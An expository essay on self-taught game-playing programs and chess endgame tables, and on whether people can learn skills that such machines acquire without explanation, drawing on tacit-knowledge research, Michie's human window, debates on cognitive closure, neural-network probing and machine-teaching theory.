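# Machines that teach skills people cannot understand: the productivity case and the problem of dependence

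## Self-taught systems and three ways to use what they know

A self-taught system is a computer program that acquires a skill from its own trials or computation rather than from human examples or advice. The best-known ones play board games, and several play better than the best humans. Engineers have since used the same family of methods to run data centres, control plasma in fusion reactors and design computer chips, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts.

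A program of this kind can be right where the experts are wrong, but its output usually comes with no explanation. Anyone who owns the program can use that output. It is much less clear whether people could also learn the skill, or what happens to those who keep relying on output they can neither explain nor fully check.

### Learning by self-play

Programs teach themselves in two main ways, and self-play is the more famous. The standard examples come from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Its program AlphaGo played Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Hand-written rules of thumb had made chess programs strong. But Go is so subtle, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, that no scientist found any that worked, so AlphaGo had to learn the game itself.

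AlphaGo was not fully self-taught. It used neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas whose numerical settings (parameters) change during training, and its engineers first trained one of them to predict the moves of human experts. Only then did the program improve by playing against itself. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from the rules alone. Its training is a loop:

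1. The program plays a game against itself. For each position the network puts out a probability for every move, **p**, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before moving, the program searches: it tries out continuations, 1,600 per move in the first training run, and spends more of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The share of tries that each move receives forms a second and usually better set of probabilities, **π**.
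2. At the end of the game the rules settle the result, *z*: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss.
3. The training procedure nudges the parameters so that *v* comes closer to *z*, and **p** closer to **π**.
4. The adjusted network guides the next games. Better guidance makes the search stronger, and stronger games make better training material.

At the start the parameters are random and the games are nonsense. Written out, the adjustment in step 3 tries to make this quantity small:

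$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third, where θ is the parameters and *c* is a chosen weight, discourages the network from fitting its own games too closely. There are no other terms, so training does not reward the network for being intelligible to a person.

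After 36 hours of this, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's top professionals. After 72 hours and some 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, with draws scoring 0. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours, though that figure is a little misleading because 5,000 specialised processors generated practice games throughout. The match result is more straightforward, as AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games.

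AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had written down, such as pawn structure and king safety, so a reader could look up what it took into account. AlphaZero's advantage seems to have come from choosing better which positions to examine, and its knowledge of how to choose them was stored in the parameters of a network, which nobody had written.

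These programs rediscovered much of what people already knew. AlphaGo Zero found on its own the standard corner sequences that Go professionals study, called *joseki*, and later played some variations that no professional had known. It learned the "ladder", a capturing pattern that human beginners meet early on, only late in its training. The researchers also trained a twin network to predict expert moves. The twin was better at predicting what a professional would play, but within a day the self-taught program was playing better than the twin. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

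### Move 37

The public had already seen something of this in March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers tell pupils to play this move on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that some players suspected the human operator had misplaced the stone. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He lost the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

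Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and people have repeated the number ever since. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, explains that it came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is one program's estimate of how people play. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. Since a person also found a 1-in-10,000 move, rarity alone is poor evidence of knowledge beyond human reach.

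The better evidence is the reaction of people who should have been able to explain the move. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, watched the match from the company's London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program's workings was narrating. The narrator stopped in surprise, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two guessing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Although they were colleagues of the program's builders and had access to the technology, they were in much the same position as the audience.

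### Working backwards from won positions

The other way for a program to teach itself is to work through every case, without practice or guessing. This is feasible in chess once only a few pieces remain, because the number of possible positions is then manageable.

To find which positions White can win, the program lists every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks those in which Black is already in checkmate. It then works backward. First it marks every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position, since White wins these in one move. Then it marks the positions in which every legal move by Black leads to a position White wins. It repeats these two steps, noting the number of moves each time, until a full pass adds nothing new. White cannot force a win from any position left unmarked. A capture leads to an ending with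 fewer pieces, so the builders solve those endings first. Barring a programming error, the resulting table gives exact answers, whereas AlphaZero has only very good estimates.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed several such tables in the 1980s, and they contradicted the textbooks. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) gives two cases. Thompson's table showed that a king and two bishops beat a king and knight, even against a well-known defensive formation that endgame books had said would hold. The computation also contradicted the specialist literature on queen against two bishops, where one example of best play ran to 71 moves.

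### Skill without words

The table for queen against two bishops covers about 121 million positions and uses roughly one byte for each. That byte records whether White wins from the position and, if so, in how many moves. A player can follow the winning line to the end and confirm that it wins. But the table contains no plan or principle, such as "first drive the king to the edge", so somebody has to find one, if it exists.

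Systems that learn through self-play store what they know in a different form, but it isn't in words either. For a given move, AlphaGo Zero could output its probability, the estimated chance of winning and the number of times the search tried it. The network's parameters underlie those figures, but they don't contain the whole skill either. When Silver and colleagues tested the network without the search, its Elo rating was 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program (a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four). A large part of the playing strength comes from a search that runs afresh for every move, so even a perfect understanding of the network would leave much of the skill unexplained.

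Dharna and colleagues point out that newer programs can produce justifications in English. These justifications help only if they match the computation that picked the move, and someone would have to show separately that they do.

People also have skills that they can use but cannot put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he observed that we can know more than we can tell. For example, hardly anyone can say how they pick out a friend's face in a crowd. Builders of "expert systems", programs of the 1970s and 1980s meant to give specialist advice, ran into this problem when they interviewed specialists to write down the rules they used. The specialists were confident that they could state their rules, but Michie and Hayes-Michie called this confidence ill founded "except in rare and special cases". They also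 thought that the harder the skill, the larger the share of it that nobody, including the expert, can access.

So a machine's inability to explain its skill does not by itself show that people cannot learn from it, since apprentices have long learned from experts who could not explain theirs. But it may matter that master and apprentice are both human. They notice similar things and tire at similar depths of calculation, and a master who cannot state a rule can still see where the pupil is going wrong. A table of 121 million numbers lacks these advantages unless someone builds a way to teach from it.

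### Doing, directing and teaching

Someone might want three different things from a self-taught system, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a program has learned by trial and error how to put the forty stops on a delivery round in a good order, allowing for traffic, parking and customers who are only in after four.

*Doing* means that the machine performs the whole task, as when a driverless van plans a delivery round and drives it. *Directing* means that the machine tells a person each step, as when an app shows a driver the next address. *Teaching* means that the driver becomes able to put a new set of forty stops in a good order without the app. The labels describe how a program is used, since the same route planner could be used in all three ways.

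While the app is running, delivery times can't show whether it is directing the driver or teaching her, because the parcels arrive at the same time either way. The test is to switch the app off and measure again. Suppose the driver needs nine hours for a round she plans herself and seven and a half when she follows the app. After three months, her employer switches the app off and gives her a round she has never driven. If she needs nine hours again, the app only directed her. If she needs eight, she has kept an hour of the ninety minutes the app was saving, and it has probably taught her something. If she needs nine and a half, she has lost some of the skill she had before.

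The test is meaningful only if the round is new, since otherwise the driver may just be remembering old routes. The employer also needs to compare her with a similar driver who spent the same three months working without the app, because most people would learn something from three months of driving.

Most work on artificial intelligence has aimed to build systems that do tasks or direct people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write that people usually treat these systems as problem-solving machines, and propose using them to teach instead. For example, a program that diagnoses cancer more accurately than doctors is useful, but teaching doctors the grounds for its diagnoses might let them do things that neither they nor the program could do before. The researchers tested the idea by using AlphaZero to teach chess grandmasters.

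### A project from the 1980s

The ambition is older than any of these programs. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and Jean Hayes-Michie pursued it at the Turing Institute in Glasgow with money from the US Army, and delivered their final report in December 1988. They wanted software that could tutor human experts in fields "beyond unaided human grasp". They called such a field an ultra-complex domain, meaning one so complex that no effective human concepts of it exist and experts could not construct any on their own. Their examples included routeing and the control of industrial processes with many variables. They worked on chess endings because those were cheap and easy to control.

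The project had five aims, which built on one another. The software was to form concepts from an expert's examples, check machine-made databases, reduce a database of raw facts to concepts, do the same in an ultra-complex domain, and teach the resulting concepts to human experts. Michie and Hayes-Michie justified this on safety as well as practical grounds. They argued that knowledge in a computer should take a form that both machines and people can interpret, and that without this it would be dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control or nuclear accident warning.

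They did not get near the fifth aim. They had chosen queen against two bishops as their hard case, after the endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft had achieved only partial mastery of two bishops against knight. When the project asked thirteen grandmasters to comment on the 71-move win, three replied, and all three asked that nobody publish their remarks. The software work in the last six months was on the third aim, using the deliberately easy test of telling legal from illegal positions with only two kings and a rook on the board. From two examples, a program called CIGOL proposed a new relation between the numbers of the rows on which the two kings stood (4 and 5, 5 and 6), which its user recognised and named "adjacent". This was a real step in machine learning at the time, but any beginner at chess already has the concept. Teaching was still only planned, and the report announces a trial in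 which teenagers new to chess would try to learn the legality rule from examples.

Programs far stronger than anything in Glasgow in 1988 now exist, so there is no longer a shortage of superhuman skill to teach. Can people learn such a skill well enough to use it with the app switched off, when no one can state what the skill consists of? If they can, how much would that add to what the machine already delivers by doing the work or giving directions? If they cannot, or nobody tries, what do they risk by following directions they cannot judge?

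## What it means for a skill to be beyond human understanding

Whether people can learn a skill that nobody can put into words depends a good deal on why nobody can. AlphaGo's move 37 left people who knew both Go and the program guessing for an hour or two. Several different situations could leave experts guessing like this, and in most of them people may still be able to learn the skill.

When people call a skill beyond human understanding, they may mean only that nobody has thought of the idea yet, though anyone could follow it once shown. They may mean that people can do it but can't explain how, or that each step is clear but the whole is too large for anyone to hold in mind. Or they may mean that no concept a human could form fits the skill. Only this last case would rule out teaching altogether, so people should be slow to conclude that they are facing it.

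### Nobody has thought of it yet

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them before paying for their feed, but the comb and other visible signs of sex appear only about a month after hatching. According to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), people kept chickens for centuries without being able to tell newly hatched males from females by looking, until the Japanese found a way in the late 1920s. The sexer gently opens the chick's vent and examines a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. In 1934 a Japanese delegation demonstrated the method in British Columbia to people from hatcheries in Washington State, and schools for chick sexers opened that year in Washington and in Petaluma, California.

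The main thing missing was knowledge of where to look. Biederman and Shiffrar give a smaller example, with side-view drawings of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact. Most people have seen both kinds on television but still can't tell them apart. A one-sentence rule is enough to teach them: if the back of the turret is completely rounded, with no notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. The rule sorts all seven drawings correctly, though that is a small test.

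People can easily understand some of what machines discover. Ken Thompson's endgame table showed that two bishops beat a knight. Any chess player could understand that result at once, but knowing it doesn't teach them how to win.

Before anyone discovers how to do it, a skill that people can learn looks just like one they can't. A poultry farmer in 1925 could have argued that no human eye could tell the sex of a newly hatched chick, because people with a strong financial motive had failed for centuries, but he would have been proved wrong within about five years.

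### People can do it but cannot say how

Chick sexing is a well-known example of tacit knowledge. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), expert sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. They look and simply "see" a male or a female. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professionals, who estimated their best accuracy at 99.4% on average, at a rate of 960 chicks an hour. They estimated that it took a little over two months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best.

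Irving Biederman, a psychologist, tried on and off for almost twenty years to work out from a published figure how male chicks differed from females, without success. All but one of the colleagues he asked admitted that they had failed too. He and Margaret Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical spot in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the genital bead bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the contrast.

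They then tested whether novices could use the rule. Thirty-six students and staff from two universities, with no experience of chick sexing, sorted 18 pictures into males and females. Half of them then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet. It told them to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between the ends of the lobes or just above them. The swelling would look round, like a ball, in a male and pointed or flat in a female. Everyone then sorted the same pictures again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among the novices who had read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% among the others. The professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

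The test differed from the professionals' usual work, so it doesn't show that a minute's reading beats their average of 24 years of practice. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and no sexer in the study had seen such pictures before. At work they hold a live chick and can press on the bead to see how its shape changes, which a novice with a sheet of instructions could not do safely or fast. The two groups of novices also came from different universities, so the comparison between them is less reliable than it would have been with random assignment.

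The pattern of mistakes is harder to dismiss. Before the instruction, the pictures that novices got wrong were only weakly related to the ones that professionals got wrong (the correlation across pictures was 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups were getting mostly the same pictures wrong. We would expect this if the novices had learned to use the professionals' cue, whether or not the professionals could have named it.

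People thought chick sexing couldn't be put into words partly because of how it was taught. Some sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none recalled a teacher showing them a simple diagram, because they had all learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. Biederman and Shiffrar got a rule from Carlson, who had never needed to state one, by asking him to point.

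The sheet did not cover everything. After the first few months, much of what a sexer learned was how to recognise rare types in which the usual cue is hard to see. One sexer said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that experts probably learn to recognise each of these types individually. They suggest that trainees would learn them much faster from an album of labelled pictures than by waiting for each type to turn up, but they did not test this.

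Someone other than the holder of a skill can explain it, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from a machine. Programs can now tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors did not know how to do, and an outsider might in principle study such a program as Biederman studied Carlson. But Carlson's cue was easy for people to see. People can tell at a glance whether an outline bulges or dips, while they are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, rules that combine separate features, such as "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover", are also extraordinarily hard to learn. If a program's decision rests on the sum of hundreds of faint measurements, someone could circle exactly the right part of the picture without helping a novice learn the skill.

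### Every step is clear but the whole is too large

At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. Masters can ordinarily win this ending against any human opponent, but here the defending moves came from another of Thompson's tables, with about 4 million entries. According to Donald Michie's account, reprinted in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the two tried repeatedly and failed every time. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but nobody could tell them because the table contained none.

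Each move in this chess ending is understandable on its own. The rules fit on a page, and a player can check any single line by playing it out. People struggle because there are so many lines, and Michie tried to explain exactly how this overwhelms them with his notion of the human window.

He started by observing that a player can find the right move in two extreme ways. One is to look it up in a table. Printed at 400 entries to the page, the queen-and-rook table would fill 10,000 pages, and a patient person could use it to play perfectly without any thought and with no idea why the moves were right. The other is to start with only the rules and work out every continuation to the end. Anyone can understand that method and see that it is correct, but nobody can carry it out.

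Between the extremes a player can trade memory against calculation. She might learn rules that cover whole classes of position ("when the pieces stand roughly like this, play that"), which are far fewer than the entries in the table but require her to classify what she sees. Or she might divide the win into stages, each with a goal of its own, and calculate only as far as the next goal. To see how much stages can save, suppose that a player has ten legal moves at every turn. Looking *d* turns ahead then means considering about 10^*d* lines of play, so twelve turns, six for each side, come to a million million. If she can split the task into *k* equal stages, the number falls to roughly

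$$k \times 10^{d/k}$$

With six stages of two turns each, that is 600. In exchange she has to remember six goals and recognise which of them applies.

The human window is the range of methods that a person can both understand and carry out, and some skills may not have one. Dividing a chess ending into stages helps only if it has halfway points that a player can recognise and aim for. Van Emden and Vellino argue that methods in the middle of the range are also efficient for computers, because the first steps away from either extreme save a great deal of memory or calculation and later steps save less. They may well be right, but a method that is efficient for a computer can still be far too much for a person. Michie treated the existence of a window as something to find out for each task. Later researchers have turned his idea into measurable limits on explanations, under the name "cognitive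 window".

Michie had a practical reason for caring. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put computers in charge of a mill that rolls hot slabs into thin sheet, and kept its operators on to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the line was doing under computer control. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was running well. Later, having learned to stand back, they failed to act when they were needed. According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie blamed the lack of a "conceptual interface", a description of the machine's behaviour in terms the operators could use.

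Michie studied the problem in chess endings, where Roycroft agreed to find out how far a person could get with two bishops against a knight. *Expert Against Oracle* (1988) reports the result. The ending has about 250 million positions, and the longest wins take 66 moves. Roycroft studied privately for months, using sample solutions that showed perfect play by both sides, but he could not yet look up his own positions in the database.

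He then won eight of ten test positions, with an efficiency of 38% of optimal. If that figure is the fewest moves needed to win divided by the number he took, he needed a little over 100 moves for a win that was possible in 40. He seems to have known roughly how to win, but not how to do it quickly.

The plan included a second test, after Roycroft had had full use of the database. No score for it seems to be on record. It would have shown how much a person gains from being able to query the machine. Roycroft had achieved "partial mastery", which led Michie and Hayes-Michie to look for a harder ending.

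The experiment is weak evidence for any general claim. It tested only Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie called the world's foremost endgame scholar, on ten positions, with no comparable player who had not studied the solutions. Still, the result fits a skill that is too large for a person to master rather than one that people cannot understand at all. Roycroft had divided one of the longest wins into five phases, in line with the idea of the human window, and his magazine *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win the ending. He had found usable concepts by working with the machine's output, although they were not good enough for efficient play.

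The survey of grandmasters on queen against two bishops is weaker evidence. The invitation enclosed the 71-move win and asked players to describe its main features, such as phases of play, and, if they wished, to suggest underlying principles and names for recurring patterns. It offered Roycroft's five phases from the easier ending as a guide. Only three of the thirteen players replied, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed to awe at the problem's complexity. They may be right, but people leave letters unanswered for many reasons. The players were also asked to extract principles from a single game, which is too little to expect them to say much.

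Michie's ultra-complex domains belong here too, although the name may suggest that no human concept could ever fit them. He hoped that machines would form concepts in these domains that experts could then be taught. In a lecture, Michie (1989) listed limits on people's ability to construct theories separately from limits on their ability to grasp solutions, and his hopes for machine teaching depended on people being able to understand more than they could work out themselves.

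Whether a skill is too large to understand also depends on how it is presented and to whom. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes intelligibility as a relation between the machine, what it communicates and the person receiving it. The two-bishops ending is hopeless to learn as 121 million bytes, but Roycroft, at least, could partly play it when it was presented as five phases.

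### No human concept fits it at all

The strongest claim about the limits of understanding comes from philosophy rather than chess. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. More time or better notes would not help a mind that was closed in this sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

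1. Different kinds of mind can grasp different things. A monkey can understand some things that a rat cannot, and people can understand some things that a monkey cannot.
2. Human minds are one more evolved kind, so there may be truths that they in turn cannot reach.
3. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. People know consciousness by introspection and the brain by perception, and neither shows them the property that links the two. Nor could they reach it by building on the concepts that introspection and perception provide.
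4. So this property exists, and people cannot grasp it.

The first two steps make closure possible, and they are hard to reject outright. McGinn's critics have concentrated on the third, which has to show that a particular truth is closed. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that he confuses being unable to represent a true theory with being unable to find it intuitively satisfying. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great precision, though many of them admit that it makes no intuitive sense. The distinction matters for machine skills too, since a grandmaster might learn to play a strange kind of move well and still feel that it looks wrong.

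David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any such limit exists. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he takes issue with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that aspects of reality might be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Readers argue over the passage in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. His reasoning can also be set out in steps:

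1. Human brains, like computers, can run any program that can run at all, given enough time and memory.
2. Tools can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
3. So if some other mind surpasses ours only in speed or memory, people can catch up with the help of tools.
4. If the supposed limit is of another kind, which no tool could remedy, then the claim is that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch regards this as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.
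5. So people can understand whatever can be explained.

The fourth step is the weak one as it stands. Rees and McGinn can accept that everything has an explanation and still hold that people may be unable to grasp some of those explanations. Deutsch gives a fuller answer in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *David Deutsch*. Suppose that aliens have a special piece of brain that lets them form a concept we lack. Deutsch argues that this piece can only be a computer of some sort, so engineers could build a device that computed the same signals and connect it to a human brain. The person with the device would then have the concept. This reply is coherent, but it is a long way from the claim that people as they are can understand everything.

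Limited time and memory are also a problem for Deutsch's view. One participant in the online discussion argues that a limit on quantity becomes a limit on quality, because it restricts which theories a person can entertain at all. Another answers that people can create as much memory as they need. But memory outside the head may not be enough for understanding. Someone with an endless notebook could carry out a vast calculation one symbol at a time without knowing what it was about, and if anything understood the result, it would be the person and the notebook together. Deutsch concedes to Patel that some problems would take longer to solve than the age of the universe, and Patel doubts that anyone can easily expand the speed and memory of a human brain.

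This dispute matters less for teaching than one might expect, because Deutsch's claim allows people to use pencils, computers and even implants, whereas the test for teaching is what a person can do once the machine is off. Even if he is right, Berliner and Day would still fail to win from their winning position against the table. The dispute does affect how long people should keep trying, because a better explanation or tool may always turn up if Deutsch is right, while for some skills neither ever will if McGinn is right.

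It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a skill is closed in McGinn's sense. Nobody can produce the missing concept and show that people fail to form it. Researchers can observe repeated failures to understand the skill, but they would observe the same failures if the skill were merely too large, or if nobody had yet pointed out the right feature.

### Looking for human concepts inside a chess network

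*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) may look like more direct evidence. It examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network passes each position through 18 successive layers of calculation and then outputs a move. The researchers asked whether familiar human ideas were present in these layers.

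They chose six ideas that chess teachers use, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is well placed and hard to drive away). For each idea, they took positions that experts had labelled as showing it and positions that did not show it. They recorded the numbers that layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 produced for these positions, then trained three kinds of probe, which are small separate programs that use only those numbers to detect whether the idea is present. If a probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the layer contains information about the idea in a form that is easy to extract.

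In the early layers the probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations go from human-like to "alien" as it gets closer to choosing its move. If that were right, the part of the network that matters most for strong play would be the furthest from human thought.

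They also tried the probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, so memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions, and they took this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the idea and the probe. The drop was quite small for control of the centre.

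The decline across layers seems real, since it appears with all three kinds of probe, but it does not show that the later layers contain something no human concept could fit. The probes tested only six ideas, a tiny part of what chess players know. The later layers could contain many other human concepts, such as "this piece has no safe square" or "Black is threatening mate", that probes for knight outposts would not find. A failed probe also does not prove that information is absent, since it may be there in a form the probe cannot read. The most elaborate probe did worse than the simpler ones, which suggests that the amount of training data or the design of the probe also affected the scores.

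The decline could also have a more ordinary explanation. The network's last task is to choose a move, and by then it may no longer need the information that led to the choice. Similarly, a shopper who has added up her bill can forget the price of the bread, and her arithmetic is still understandable even though the total doesn't show that price.

The network's builders trained it to match the judgements of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, so the result may not carry over to a self-taught system like AlphaZero. Even if a program's internal concepts were quite unlike ours, people might still be able to learn from it. Baskar and colleagues point out that a machine can represent its knowledge in any way, provided it can communicate the how and the why in a form people can follow.

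Lomasov and colleagues searched the network for ideas that chess players already had. To find out whether its later layers contain an idea that players lack but could learn, someone would have to extract it, show it to a player, and see whether she plays better.

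## How a machine can teach by example and by explanation

A new idea found inside a chess network would still have to be taught to a player. A machine could do this by choosing examples for her to study or by stating the rule in words. Examples are the natural place to start, because a program can supply them even when nobody can state the rule.

### Choosing the right examples

Suppose a potter's kiln has settings from 1 to 1,000, and a certain glaze cracks at 618 and at every setting above it. The potter knows there is a cut-off but not where it is. If she tries settings at random, she will need something like a thousand firings to locate it to within about one setting. She will need far fewer if she chooses each setting using the earlier results. She tries 500 and the glaze survives, so the cut-off must be higher. She tries 750 and it cracks, so the cut-off is 750 or lower. Each firing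 halves the range, and because 2^10 is 1,024, about ten firings are enough.

A colleague who already knows the cut-off can teach it to her with two examples, a firing at 617 that the glaze survives and one at 618 that cracks it. Two examples would still be enough if the kiln had a million settings, but finding the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range would take about twenty firings. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces the field with a similar comparison. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows the rule and looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead a particular learner to it.

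Goldman and Kearns (1991), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, called this number the teaching dimension. It is the smallest number of examples that is always enough for a helpful teacher to single out any one rule from a collection of possible rules. For cut-offs it is two, as *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) illustrates with the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem in a more general form:

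$$\min_{D}\; \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D), \qquad \hat\theta = \text{Learner}(D)$$

Here *D* is the set of examples, and θ̂ is the rule the learner infers from them. The teaching risk measures how far that rule is from what the teacher wanted. The teaching cost may simply be the number of examples, and η is a chosen weight. The second equation is the hard part, because the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from any set of examples.

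A small example shows how much depends on this prediction. Suppose the teacher wants a learning program to conclude that *y* is always twice *x*. One example, *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, is enough for a program that draws a line from zero through the point. But some programs use ridge regression, which pulls the slope of the line toward zero. With the strength of that pull set to 1, such a program concludes from the same example that *y* equals *x*. To get the right answer from one example at *x* = 1, the teacher has to claim that *y* is 4, which is false. Zhu and colleagues remark that a lying teacher may raise ethical questions in education.

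A teacher of human pupils mostly has to guess how they learn. A geologist may know exactly where the boundary between igneous and metamorphic rock lies, but she can teach it only by choosing samples, and the best choice depends on how her students generalise from them. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, suggested using models of the learner from cognitive psychology to help design the best lessons. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, object that machine teaching theory usually assumes the teacher has perfect knowledge of factors such as the student's learning rate and background knowledge, which makes it hard to apply in a real classroom. A teacher without that knowledge can still occasionally ask the student about a new case and adjust the lesson to the answer, as human tutors do.

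The theory does fit self-taught systems in one useful respect. Zhu and colleagues allow for a teacher who knows what the rule gives in every case but cannot write it down compactly. Ken Thompson's endgame tables similarly give the correct result for any position a teacher might want to show. A program could therefore search such a table for instructive positions, if it could roughly predict how a player would interpret them.

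### Rules that no examples convey

The potter learned the cut-off from two examples because she already believed that there was a single cut-off. In the formal theory, a learner starts with a set Θ of rules that she is able to consider. After seeing the examples *D*, she keeps only the rules that fit them:

$$VS(D) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \theta \text{ is consistent with } D\}$$

Teaching succeeds when the correct rule is the only one left. Examples can cross rules off the list, but they cannot add any.

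Now suppose that the glaze cracks only at settings from 300 to 700. The potter still assumes that there is one cut-off, with cracking above it. If her colleague shows her that the glaze survives at 299 and cracks at 300, she will wrongly conclude that it cracks at every setting from 300 up. If he also shows her that it survives at 701, no single cut-off fits, and she has no rule left. More examples will not help, because the correct rule was never among those she considered.

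This is a serious problem for teaching superhuman skills. A program may have learned to combine features of a position in a way no player has considered, so a player could study thousands of its moves and keep finding rules that almost work. But people can add new rules to their list. After the surprise at 701, a real potter would probably wonder whether the glaze cracks only within a certain range. The formal result depends on the assumption that the learner cannot come up with new rules, which is roughly what McGinn claims about human minds and consciousness.

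Even when the correct rule is on the list, the learner may need far too many examples. For example, a player might see 1,000 chess positions that all look won for White and suspect that either all of them are won or exactly one is a draw. If one is a draw, the teacher only has to show her that position. If none is, he has to go through all 1,000, since any position he leaves out could be the exception. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved a much stronger result. For some fairly short formulas that combine yes-or-no features using only "and" and "or", the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

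In both cases a sentence of explanation would help where examples do not. The potter's colleague could say that the glaze cracks only in a band, and the chess teacher could say that there are no exceptions, although the player would have to trust him. This is the main reason to want explanations from a machine as well as examples.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria for programs that learn, described in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018). A program meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The *strong* criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. The *ultra-strong* criterion further requires it to teach its rules to the user, who must understand them and their consequences and then perform better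 than someone who has studied only the data.

AlphaZero improves with practice but produces no written rules, so by itself it meets only the weak criterion. Programs that learned chess endings as decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no questions, went further. Anyone can read the symbols in a decision tree, but that isn't always enough to teach what the program knows. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that these trees were so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding them.

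In Besold and Uckelman's wording, the ultra-strong criterion is about "joint performance", which could include a person who still has the machine beside her. Ai and colleagues use a stricter measure that fits the test of switching the machine off. They give one group of people a set of examples to study and give another group an explanation of what a program learned from the same examples. Then they test everyone on new cases without help. The explanatory effect is the difference between the two groups' mean scores:

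$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

Here *C*ₑₓ is the mean score of the people who had the explanation, and *C* is the mean score of those who had only the examples. The effect is specific to the rule, the explanation and the population of learners, so it may differ for another group. If people with the explanation get 70% of the new cases right and people with only the examples get 62%, the explanatory effect is 8 percentage points. If the first group scores lower than the second, the effect is negative, and Ai and colleagues call the explanation harmful.

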